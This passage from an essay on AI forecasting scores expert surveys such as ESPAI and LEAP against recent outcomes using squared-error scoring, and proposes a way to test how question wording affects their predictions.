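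The most striking error was in mathematics. In ESPAI's 2024 round, which Todd cites, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI solved one of these in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. AI Impacts appears to have posted the 2024 round's results in September 2026, so the 2023 figures are no longer the newest.

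The 28-year gap overstates how badly the researchers did. A median date of 2054 means an even chance of an earlier date, and a fair score depends on the probability people gave to 2026. Todd's forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Under squared-error scoring, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst, that forecast scores 0.86, while an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25.

LEAP's experts disagreed widely on the same subject, and reporting only their median would have hidden the ones who turned out to be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. An answer of 81% now scores 0.04, and an answer of 30% scores 0.49.

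These misses have a common cause, so they aren't separate evidence that forecasters are too cautious. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who predicted progress halfway between the old trend and the new one were then too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. If the old trend had returned, their caution would have looked wise on every question. Ten misses of this kind are therefore closer to one or two independent mistakes.

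### Accurate forecasters with different dates

The best benchmark forecasters in the AI Digest's survey did not all give similar dates for HLMI, so their accuracy isn't a good reason to prefer earlier or later dates. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The early group predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

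People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what high scores lead to. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. They differ crucially on how much benchmark progress brings HLMI closer, and Erdil has argued that HLMI is several decades away. A year of benchmark results can't show which of them is right. Revenue or measured effects on AI research would be a better test, but these are harder to forecast and take longer to appear.

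A forecaster's record also can't make up for a vague question, because even someone with a perfect score on every benchmark has to decide what "singularity" means before dating it. Scoring near-term forecasts tests a person's judgment about things with clear outcomes. To test the wording, researchers would have to ask different versions of one question and score the answers after the event.

ESPAI already has the data for one such test. For each of 39 tasks, about 250 respondents, split at random between the two answer formats, estimated when AI would be able to do it. AI can now easily do some of those tasks. For each task, an analyst could calculate the probability that respondents in each format gave to AI succeeding by the end of 2026, then score it against the outcome. If respondents gave 60% in one format and 40% in the other for a task AI can now do, the squared errors are 0.16 and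 0.36. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, although it would help show whether the team was right to give the formats equal weight.

The analyst would first have to decide when AI achieved each task, which isn't obvious, since the team kept every task from 2016 whether or not it thought AI could already do it. Fixed probabilities generally produce earlier dates, and AI has mostly progressed faster than people expected, so that format would probably score better even if all it did was make everyone answer too early. Tasks where progress has been slow would better test whether the format helps people say what they know. ESPAI's list includes a few candidates that require a physical body, such as folding laundry and outrunning humans in a 5-kilometre race through city streets.
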